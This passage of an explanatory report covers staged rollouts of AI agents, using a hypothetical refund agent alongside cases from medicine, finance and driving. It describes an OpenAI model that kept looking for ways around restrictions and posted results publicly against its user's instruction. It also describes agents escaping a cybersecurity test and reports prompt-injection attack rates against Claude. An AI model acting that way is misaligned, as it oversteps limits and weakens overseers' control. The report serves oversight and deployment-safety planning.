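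On November 24, 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It had built a new test in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported that, with improved safeguards, attacks on its newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 1.4% of the time, but said that a rate of around 1% "still represents meaningful risk". On December 18, it extended access to the other paid plans.

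General availability followed in August 2026. Every paid plan already had access, so the larger change was in what Claude could do without asking. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Claude now approves actions automatically unless the user switches this off. One set of programs scans what Claude reads for hidden instructions. Another compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match.

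By then, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newer models, even without these additional programs, so Anthropic retired it. It replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers:

| Date of report | Attacks | Model | Less protected | More protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
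| August 2026 | Professional testers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
| August 2026 | Professional testers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The tests behind these rows differ, so the rates can't be read as a decline from 23.6% to 0%. Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 scored 1.4% in one test and 16.7% in another, about twelve times as high. The tests used different attacks, model settings and grading programs. The original test later ran in a different Anthropic product, Claude Cowork. The rates also leave out attacks the model never encountered. In the newest test, Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the other models, so even rates from the same test have different denominators.

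Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. They show that the pilot's safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate, and that Opus 5 resists the newest attacks far better than Opus 4.5. They don't prove that the risk is zero. In the newest test, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against another model, Claude Fable 5, with full protection, all in what Anthropic considered low-severity situations. If no attack succeeds in a test of 123 cases, the true rate for similar attacks could still be 2.4%, and real attackers will look for attacks that no test contains.

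A retailer can't copy the informed pilot exactly, because Claude's pilot users chose to take part and bore much of the risk themselves, while the refund agent's mistakes affect customers who may not know it exists. If the retailer asked for volunteers and promised faster refunds, the offer would attract fraudsters. The retailer could instead choose customers at random, tell them that an AI system is handling their request, and give them an easy way to reach a clerk. Customers who know this can report errors sooner, which shortens the detection lag.

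### What limited internal use revealed at OpenAI

A developer's own staff can serve as the small group. OpenAI gave its employees monitored access to a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

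Many of OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, so a long session could lead to something nobody would have approved even if each step looked acceptable. For example, a refund agent could send free goods to a thief by correcting a customer's address, reopening an old order and then sending a replacement there, each of which might be a routine change.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the model retained instructions less well in long sessions, and trained it to retain them better. A new monitor reviewed the whole session and could pause it and alert the user, who then decided whether to continue.

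Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This was a limited check, because a replayed model doesn't always repeat its original behaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access and wrote on July 20, 2026, that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That finding covers only monitored internal use. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face.

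Only a small group could use the model, but in one case it published its results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. An agent can affect outsiders even when few people may use it, so an internal trial needs the same controls on outside actions as a public one.

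### When to take authority back

The retailer should decide in advance what will send the agent back to shadow mode, because a team that has just announced a successful launch may be reluctant to reverse it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends watching how often people override the agent, how often they reverse its changes, how often it declines to act, and how many cases fall outside the types it is approved to handle.

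For the refund agent, the rules might be:

| What happens | Immediate response | What restores authority |
|---|---|---|
| One unauthorised payment or one leak of customer data | Stop every write and return to shadow mode | The team finds the cause, tests the repair in the copy and restarts the count |
| Staff cancel ten or more of the agent's refunds in a week | Return to shadow mode | The agent meets the original threshold on new cases |
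| The model, its instructions or a payment tool changes | Return to shadow mode | Replay and new shadow cases, more of them for larger changes |
| The agent keeps trying blocked actions | Pause the case and have a person read the whole session | The person finds a harmless cause, or the team repairs the fault |
| The log contains fewer payments than the bank account | Stop every write | The records match, and staff have checked the missing cases |
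| Reviewers miss most of the planted errors | Stop counting unreported errors as evidence, and lower the cap | Reviewers catch enough errors in a new sample |
| Many requests are of a new kind | Send those requests to staff | Evidence from shadow mode on that kind |

Setting a threshold like the one in the second row takes some arithmetic. Suppose the agent handles 20 small requests a day, or 140 a week, and staff normally cancel 3% of its refunds, or about four a week. By chance alone, cancellations would reach ten in only about one week in 100. If the agent's errors tripled and staff cancelled 9%, cancellations would reach ten in about 80% of weeks. A threshold of six would catch the change sooner, but it would also demote an agent whose error rate hadn't changed in about one week in four.

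Software should carry out urgent demotions without waiting for a meeting, and people should decide when to restore authority. Claude Code already does this on a small scale. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, if the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks, it eventually has to ask the user for permission. For the refund agent, the software can go further and withdraw the login that allows payments, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.

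A demotion also leaves unfinished work, such as refunds on hold and half-completed exchanges. Staff should review the held refunds before the 24 hours run out, and each open case should go to a clerk with a record of what the agent has done and promised. The retailer therefore has to keep enough trained staff to take over the agent's requests. If the agent handles all 2,000 requests a day and the clerks who used to handle them have left, the retailer can't return the agent to shadow mode without leaving customers unanswered.

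## Staged trials in medicine, finance and driving

Hospitals, banks and carmakers also test AI in stages, but mistakes by these systems can injure people or cost them their savings. The people at risk include patients and pedestrians who never chose the system. The trials differ in who checks the system's work and in how clear the condition is for moving to the next stage.

### Silent trials in hospitals

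A silent trial is medicine's version of shadow mode. A model makes predictions about current patients, but clinicians don't see its predictions, which therefore can't affect care.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructions in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The researchers measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random infant with an obstruction a higher score than a random infant without one. The AUC was 0.90 on past cases but 0.50 on new cases in the silent trial, which is no better than chance.

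The infants in the trial differed from the old cases in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Replaying the old cases again would probably not have exposed the problem, because their images were in the old format.

A diagnostic model is easier to grade in a silent trial than a refund agent. The model's prediction doesn't affect whether an infant's kidney is obstructed, so later tests can show whether the prediction was correct. A model that recommends treatments is harder to grade, because doctors see only the results of the treatment they chose. *AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial can measure an earlier outcome correlated with the one that matters.

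Recent reviews broadly agree on what a silent trial can measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists missing data, delays, accuracy in different groups of patients, and how often the model is run on patients it was not designed for. It leaves other questions to later studies in which clinicians see the output, such as whether they find the model usable, when they overrule it, and whether they trust it too much. *TRIAGE* adds that an accurate model can still do harm if it produces so many alerts that staff start to ignore them.

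*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a study in Britain's National Health Service that kept the AI's findings hidden from radiologists. The researchers reviewed the findings afterwards and used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. Because the findings were hidden, the researchers could not learn whether radiologists would find more cancers with the system's help.

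Hospitals still have no standard way to run these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the field, cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers differed widely in what they called a silent trial and in what they reported. It also found no formal guidance. Two hospitals can therefore both claim a successful silent trial after measuring different things.

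A trial still needs ethical review when the model's output is hidden, because the model processes patients' data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes American practice, in which an ethics board usually gives such studies a faster review but requires checks for bias. The guide also recommends that researchers test the model on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before clinicians use it.

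### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use an AI system for 12 months to renew prescriptions. The state promised not to enforce certain rules that would have prevented this. Regulators call such an arrangement a regulatory sandbox. Unlike the isolated copy described earlier, Utah's sandbox involves real patients who take the medicine.

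The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The permitted list has about 190 common drugs, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and blood thinners.

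A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription network Surescripts for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a licensed clinician.
3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

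Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

Under the original terms, a physician had to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI would send renewals itself and a physician would review each one afterwards. After that, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

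Utah has since approved other companies on similar terms. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published the conditions the company must meet to move from one stage to the next. Nolla Health's AI diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

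| | Doctronic, original terms | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Prescribe eight acne medicines applied to the skin |
| Physician reviews every case before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
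| Continuing checks | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

Doctronic's agreement named the measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agreed with the AI, but set no passing scores, so the state could have accepted any result. Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. A Legion trial with five disagreements in 250 requests would therefore fail.

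Legion's first gate is a rough filter. An AI that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. The second gate is much stricter. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of 98% would have less than a 1% chance of passing it.

Utah later changed the requirements for Doctronic's pilot to advance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medications now advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval.

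This is a clear improvement, because the first 250 prescriptions might otherwise have been mostly for blood pressure drugs, with almost no blood thinners. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a severe error are still consistent with a severe error rate of up to 1.2% in that group, which is high for a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The later reviews therefore matter too.

### What the first results mean

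Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information first, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

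For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and the first physician questioned six or seven of them. After the second review, about two remained in doubt. The AI passed the other 28 requests to a physician, who considered about nine of those referrals overcautious.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. In a fairer test, the second physician would also have reviewed a sample of the approved cases, without knowing the first physician's decisions.

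Neither figure would meet Legion's first gate of more than 98%, but human physicians might not meet it either. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate is about 91%, a good physician in the AI's place would also miss the gate. Legion could then meet it only if its cases are much clearer, as they may be with its shorter drug list, or if reviewers approve almost everything they see. Utah should measure how often physicians agree with each other on Legion's cases before relying on that gate.

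Doctronic also rated how much harm the disagreements could do, using a published scale of medical risk. The reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more useful than agreement alone, but Doctronic supplied both the ratings and the reviewing physicians for a trial of its own system. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Unlike clinicians in a silent trial, Doctronic's reviewers see the AI's recommendation, which may sway them. They also judge each case from the information the AI has gathered, so they can easily miss something it failed to ask about. For example, a patient might forget to mention a poor kidney test result, and neither the AI nor the physician would know. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The state's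 slides list better requirements for those records among the pilot's improvements.

Doctronic's proposal cited an earlier company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Renewing a long-term medicine requires different information and can go wrong in different ways, so the 91% rate in Utah is a better guide to how the AI handles renewals.

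The company says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, since so many referrals were overcautious. That would save patients time, but it would also change how the system handles borderline requests, where mistakes are most likely. The earlier cases would then be weaker evidence of how well the system works. The retailer's rule of restarting the count after a change to the agent would apply here.

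Utah reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. The same update, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, and that the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. A physician still approved every renewal during that period, so the safety record is for the AI and the physician together and is little evidence of what would happen if the AI worked alone.

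### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

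That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't address the board's larger worry about what happens when the prior review ends. At the time, the agreement contained no numerical standard for ending that review. The two sides later formed a joint working group, and the state removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets.

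Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, so the physician review had not simply expired on a set date. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the next stage, but the signed agreement requires a physician to review every case for the next 1,000 patients. A 10% sample would leave about 900 of those patients' renewals unchecked.

The original term ran to October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it. Nolla Health, which began prescribing that month, met the medical board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. Two other new pilots, August AI for prescription refills and Expect Fitness for pelvic-floor therapy, need written approval before they reduce human oversight. Utah's later agreements thus fixed several weaknesses that critics had found in the first.

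### AI Live Testing in British finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises a group of trials without publicly setting detailed terms for each one. Its AI Live Testing service is for firms ready to use AI with real customers, and a separate "Supercharged Sandbox" is for firms still experimenting. Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's data science unit, presents live testing as a way out of "POC paralysis", in which a project never gets beyond a proof of concept (Towers, 2026).

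Each firm receives guidance from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms and began work with the first in October 2025. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists the seven firms in the first group as NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. Their projects included helping customers resolve debts and giving financial advice.

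The second group began testing in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* lists the group's projects, which include checks for money laundering and "agentic payments", in which an AI agent makes payments for a customer. The agentic payments work is the closest public trial to the retailer's refund agent.

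The trials have not yet produced public evidence about how well such agents work. The FCA (2026) promised a report on good and poor practice before the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the list of participants is evidence that large banks want to test these systems, but not of the systems' error rates or safety.

A payments team could learn most from knowing how many payments the agent made in each trial, how many the firm reversed, how much money it failed to recover and how long it took to notice problems. It would also help to know which firms stopped a trial and why, since a report on successful projects alone would leave out the information other firms most need.

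The FCA's approach has an advantage over Utah's for participating firms, because they can discuss an awkward result with the regulator in private. But that privacy makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinize the trials. The Utah medical board could object to specific terms because the state had published them.

### Tesla's shadow mode

Driving software can injure people within seconds, so a person usually has no time to approve each action. In 2016 Tesla began using shadow mode in its customers' cars. The software ran in the background while the owner drove, and Tesla could compare what the software would have done with what the driver did.

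This works best for predictions. Suppose the software predicts that the car in the next lane will cut in. The prediction doesn't affect what the other driver does, so the recording shows a few seconds later whether the software was right. Tesla can collect the wrong predictions from many cars and train the software on them.

Shadow mode provides much weaker evidence about steering because other cars never react to what the software would have done, just as in the open-loop tests described earlier.

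In October 2020, Tesla let a small group of customers use its "Full Self-Driving" software on city streets. It later admitted more customers, partly based on their safe-driving scores, and by the end of 2022 it had opened the software to buyers across North America. Owners had to supervise the car and take over when it made a mistake.

Tesla's approach gathers experience quickly, but it depends on ordinary drivers staying alert while the car does most of the driving. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal safety regulator found that the controls in Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system, might not keep drivers attentive enough. Clerks who approve refunds also get distracted, but a driver may have only a second to respond.

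### Waymo's progression

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, used trained safety drivers and withdrew them gradually. It also separated two questions: whether a human sat at the wheel, and who could ride. San Francisco shows the order:

| When | Who could ride | Was a Waymo specialist at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Selected members of the public | Yes |
| March 2022 | Waymo employees | No |
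| After a state permit in November 2022 | Selected members of the public | No |
| June 2024 | Anyone | No |

Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but still put specialists at the wheel in San Francisco. That was sensible because San Francisco has steeper hills, denser traffic and more pedestrians. Similarly, a retailer whose agent works well in one country should return to an earlier stage before using it in a country with different refund laws.

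In California, Waymo needed regulators' approval for some steps of its rollout, even if it believed its cars were ready. One state agency issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the service to the public, and another regulates paid rides.

Employees are useful first passengers for self-driving cars because they know the risks and will report problems. However, limiting who may ride reduces the harm to people outside the car only if it also reduces the number of miles driven, since a pedestrian faces the same danger whoever is riding.

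Waymo's gradual rollout did not find every fault before the wide release. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Regulators can reasonably approve a service before anyone has proved it free of such faults, since that proof could take the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The operator then has to find and report the remaining faults quickly.

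### Cruise after October 2023

In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Less than three months later, Cruise lost its permission to operate without a human driver.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

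Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, but here it caused further injury because the car's software had assessed the situation incorrectly. An agent's fallback actions therefore need the same testing as its ordinary ones.

Cruise's dealings with regulators made the consequences much worse. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They tried to show officials the video in several meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review the matter, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not conclude that the staff had set out to deceive them.

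California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing safety and misrepresentation. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had returned to a few cities with humans at the wheel when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

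Cruise might have been suspended for the dragging alone, even if it had given a full account on the first day. But a regulator that can't rely on a company's reports has no basis for letting the company continue at a reduced level, because every intermediate stage depends on those reports. Before launch, an operator should decide who will preserve the logs after an incident and who will tell the authorities. It should also decide that the first account will include the worst known fact.

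### Testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires several of these precautions when high-risk AI systems are tested in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside it, but the requirements are a useful checklist.

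The main ones are:

- The provider submits a test plan to the national authority and gets its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out.
- The provider registers the test, with some exceptions for confidential uses.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
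- Participants give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for the deletion of their personal data.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- The provider reports serious incidents. It must fix the problem at once, or suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test.

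Under Article 61, before participants consent, they must be told the purpose of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. These tests must not harm the people involved, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards.

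Reversibility is the hardest requirement for an agent to meet. A bank can reconsider a loan that an AI system refused, although the applicant may have lost a house in the meantime. If the retailer voluntarily applied the same standard, it would have to hold every refund long enough for staff to cancel it. A driverless car could not literally meet the requirement, since nobody can reverse a collision.

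Consent has limits too. People who agree to a test may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not apply to everyone. Consent also protects only the people the provider asks. The pedestrian in San Francisco was not Cruise's customer, so a passenger's consent could not have covered her.

The Act's regulatory sandboxes, under Article 57, offer closer supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes. Utah similarly suspended some enforcement against Doctronic but left patients' right to sue intact. In both systems, the company still has a financial reason to prevent harm during the trial.

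A six-month limit would have been too short for Doctronic, which was still in its first stage after seven months. Such a limit also pressures a company to finish, so the authority should make clear that running out of time is not a reason to pass.

The conditions listed here follow the 2024 wording of the AI Act, which the EU amended in 2026. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendments would have extended testing in real conditions to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company planning a test should therefore check the current consolidated text for the scope of Article 60 and when its duties begin.

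## How fast to widen a rollout

Once the refund agent has limited authority, the retailer has to decide how quickly to send it more requests. If the retailer moves too fast, a fault will reach many customers before anyone stops the agent. But an overly slow rollout means the retailer keeps paying staff for work the agent could do, and a rare fault may take months to appear.

### How many errors a fault causes

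The number of errors a fault causes before the retailer withdraws the agent is roughly

errors = *N* × *s* × *f* × *L*

*N* is the number of requests per day, *s* the share that goes to the agent, *f* the share of those requests in which the fault causes an error, and *L* the detection lag in days.

Suppose 2,000 requests arrive each day, and an update makes the agent miscalculate refunds for partly returned orders, which are 5% of requests. If staff notice after three days, the agent makes 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 3 = 3 errors when it handles 1% of requests, and 300 at full release. Halving the time staff take to notice prevents as many errors as halving the agent's share of requests, and it doesn't slow the rollout.

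The formula works less well for rare faults, because nobody can notice an error before it happens. Suppose the agent sends one customer's details to another in one request out of 1,000. That breaks a hard gate, so the retailer withdraws the agent after the first leak. If staff need three days to discover that leak and stop the agent, the expected number of leaks is 1 + *N* × *s* × *f* × 3:

| Share | Requests per day | Average wait for the first leak | Expected leaks before withdrawal |
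|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 50 days | 1.06 |
| 10% | 200 | 5 days | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1 day | 4 |
| 100% | 2,000 | Half a day | 7 |

Starting at 10% instead of full release prevents more than five leaks on average. Starting at 1% prevents only about half a leak more than starting at 10%, and the first leak takes 45 days longer to appear. After 50 days at 1%, there is still a 37% chance that no leak has happened. A very small share works well for catching common faults in the first few days, but staying there gives the retailer little added protection against rare ones.

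### What waiting costs

At full volume the agent saves $6,000 a day before the cost of any severe errors, and at 1% it saves $60. Staying at 1% therefore forgoes up to $5,940 a day.

The cost of waiting depends on the error rate, which the retailer is still trying to learn. If the agent adds one severe error per 1,000 requests, it saves a net $2,000 a day at full volume, so each day at 1% forgoes $1,980. At 1.5 per 1,000, full release breaks even and waiting costs nothing. At 3 per 1,000, full release would lose $6,000 a day, and staying at 1% avoids almost all of that loss.

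A simple model can combine these costs. Suppose the retailer wants 3,000 cases with real authority before full release and will collect them all at one share, *s*. That takes 1.5/*s* days. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has a serious fault, and *F* the loss that the fault would cause at full release before staff stopped it. The expected cost is then

(1 − *p*) × $9,000 × (1 − *s*)/*s* + *p* × *F* × *s*

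The first part is the savings forgone if the agent is good, and the second is the damage if it is faulty. The total is lowest when

*s* = √[$9,000 × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *F*)]

If the retailer puts the chance of a serious fault at 10%, the best share is 82% for a loss of $120,000 and about 8% for a loss of $12 million. A loss a hundred times as large cuts the share only tenfold, because a smaller share also takes longer.

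An 82% share is a poor choice for a first step, even though the arithmetic is right. The model minimises the average loss, so an occasional very large loss can be offset by many small savings.

### When one error could be ruinous

Suppose an agent saves $3 per request, but in one request out of 10 million it exposes the whole customer database, at a cost of $5 million. That risk adds an average of 50 cents to the cost of each request, so a decision based on the average would favour immediate release.

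At full volume the agent handles 730,000 requests a year, so the chance of the leak is about 7% a year and about 50% over ten years. If $5 million would bankrupt the retailer, the average is misleading because it includes future savings that a bankrupt company would never collect.

Widening the rollout slowly hardly helps against such an error. Three months at 1% would cover about 1,800 requests, with a 0.018% chance of revealing the error. The retailer should prevent it with the single-order login described earlier. It can then use the rollout to control losses that it can afford individually but that could add up.

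### LinkedIn's framework

LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year when Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, proposed rules for balancing speed, quality and risk. A typical experiment was released to four successive shares of users on the way to all users. Teams spent about six days at each share, whether it was 5% or 50%.

Xu and colleagues thought this wasteful because different shares serve different purposes. If a share *q* of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/[*q*(1 − *q*)]. It is lowest at 50% and about five times as high at 5%. They therefore divide a rollout into four phases:

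1. Start with small shares to limit damage, and move on as soon as the risk looks tolerable.
2. Stay at 50% for at least a week to measure the effect.
3. If there are doubts about the servers, spend a day or less at a larger share such as 75%.
4. If long-term effects matter, keep a small group on the old version for a month or more.

Holding a rollout at a small share for a long time can do more harm than holding it at a larger share briefly. If a change cuts revenue by 1%, two weeks at 10% lose as much money as 1.4 days at full release, and LinkedIn would still not have enough data to detect the loss. Two days at 50% lose only as much as one day at full release, and LinkedIn would have enough data to detect the loss.

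LinkedIn's data showed that testing on 10% of users for one week gave a clearer result than 5% for two weeks, though most employees in a poll had expected the opposite. This is presumably because many of the same people return in the second week. That overlap matters less for refund requests, which mostly come from different customers each week. Either plan would give the retailer 1,400 requests.

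To choose the next share, Xu and colleagues define the risk of moving to a share *q* as

*R*(*q*) = |*δ*| × *g*(*r*) × *h*(*q*)

Here *δ* is the relative change in a measure such as revenue, and *r* is the proportion of traffic that the change affects. The functions *g* and *h* return *r* and *q*, or a fixed minimum if these are lower, so a disastrous change counts as risky even if very few people see it. The software picks the largest of five shares (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%) at which the data indicate a tolerable risk.

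The retailer could borrow the minimum, but two of LinkedIn's other settings would suit it badly. LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of widening a change that was too risky, and only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one, because it could identify bad changes quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, LinkedIn's software recommends widening anyway. In seven days at a 1% share, the retailer's agent would handle 140 requests. An agent that makes a severe error in one out of 100 requests has a 24% chance of making none in that time. When the evidence about severe errors is unclear, the rollout should stay at its current share.

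Xu and colleagues replayed their rules on 484 past experiments. The software would have expanded 71% of them to a 50% share, in about half the time they actually took, and stopped the other 29%. Nearly half of those it stopped had already reached a 25% share, partly because the formula assigns a higher risk to the same effect at a larger share. The replay tested speed and consistency, but not how much harm the rules would have prevented.

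### Uber's sequential tests

Uber continuously monitors its staged rollouts for harm. *Building an Intelligent Experimentation Platform with Uber Engineering* (Zhao and Feng, 2017) describes a feature that let people log in with a phone number. Uber released it in one city first and saw trips per session fall because many people could not sign in. It caught the fault before releasing the feature to the whole country.

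Frequent checks can also produce false alarms. When Uber applied an ordinary statistical test again and again to harmless changes, 50% of them set off an alarm at some point. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, reduced this to just over 30%. The rest of the problem came from treating every session as independent when the same person often had several. After Uber corrected for that, the rate fell to 5%. (AI Council's *Scalable Continuous Monitoring for Large-scale A/B Experimentation* describes a later Uber system that runs thousands of such analyses a day.)

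An alarm can stop a rollout, but the lack of one may only mean that there is too little data. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, therefore compared three ways to set the next share:

- A time-based schedule fixes the shares and dates in advance.
- A power-based schedule aims to collect enough data to detect a chosen size of change.
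- A risk-based schedule picks the largest share that keeps the probability of exceeding a loss limit below a chosen level, here 10%.

They ran each schedule 200 times on data from a real, harmless rollout, and 200 times on the same data with an artificial change averaging 5%:

| Schedule | Hours to full release (harmless change) | Hours to detection (artificial change) | Runs with the artificial change that exceeded the loss limit |
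|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slower (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 67 | 58 | 12% |
| Time-based, faster (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 63 | 52 | 22% |
| Power-based | 60 | 54 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 52 | 44 | 12% |

The risk-based schedule was the fastest and exceeded the limit no more often than the slower fixed one. With 200 runs, the difference between 12% and 14% is too small to be meaningful. But in tests on simulated data, the risk-based schedule exceeded the limit in about 10% of runs, compared with only 5% for the slower fixed schedule. A risk-based schedule uses up the risk its operator has agreed to accept, so the operator should choose the limit carefully.

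These tests tracked a common event, which occurred in about 70% of sessions. Severe errors are much harder to monitor this way. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing the change, the approximation used by Zhao and colleagues comes to about

*n* = 17 × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / *d*²

Here, *n* is the number of cases needed in each group, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances in the two groups, and *d* is the difference to detect. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 2,700 cases per group. Detecting a rise in severe errors from 1 to 2 per 1,000 takes about 51,000 cases per group, which the retailer would need 51 days to collect with half of its requests in each group. The retailer could use sequential tests on frequent warning signs, such as reopened cases and cancelled refunds, and have a person investigate every severe error.

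### A budget for losses

In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023), the company sets a loss budget before the release, which is the total loss it can accept. It also sets a tolerance *δ*, the highest acceptable probability of using up that budget.

The method divides the tolerance among the stages. If Δ₁ is the risk allowed in the first stage, Δ₂ the risk in the second, and so on up to stage *T*, the overall limit holds as long as

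1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ*ₜ*) ≤ *δ*, with *t* = *T*

If the accepted chance of using up the loss budget is 5% over five equal stages, each stage is allowed about 1%. Before each stage, the software estimates from the results so far how large the losses could become. It then gives the new version to as many users as it can, up to half, while keeping the chance of using up the budget within that stage's limit. If even the smallest group would be too risky, nobody gets the new version.

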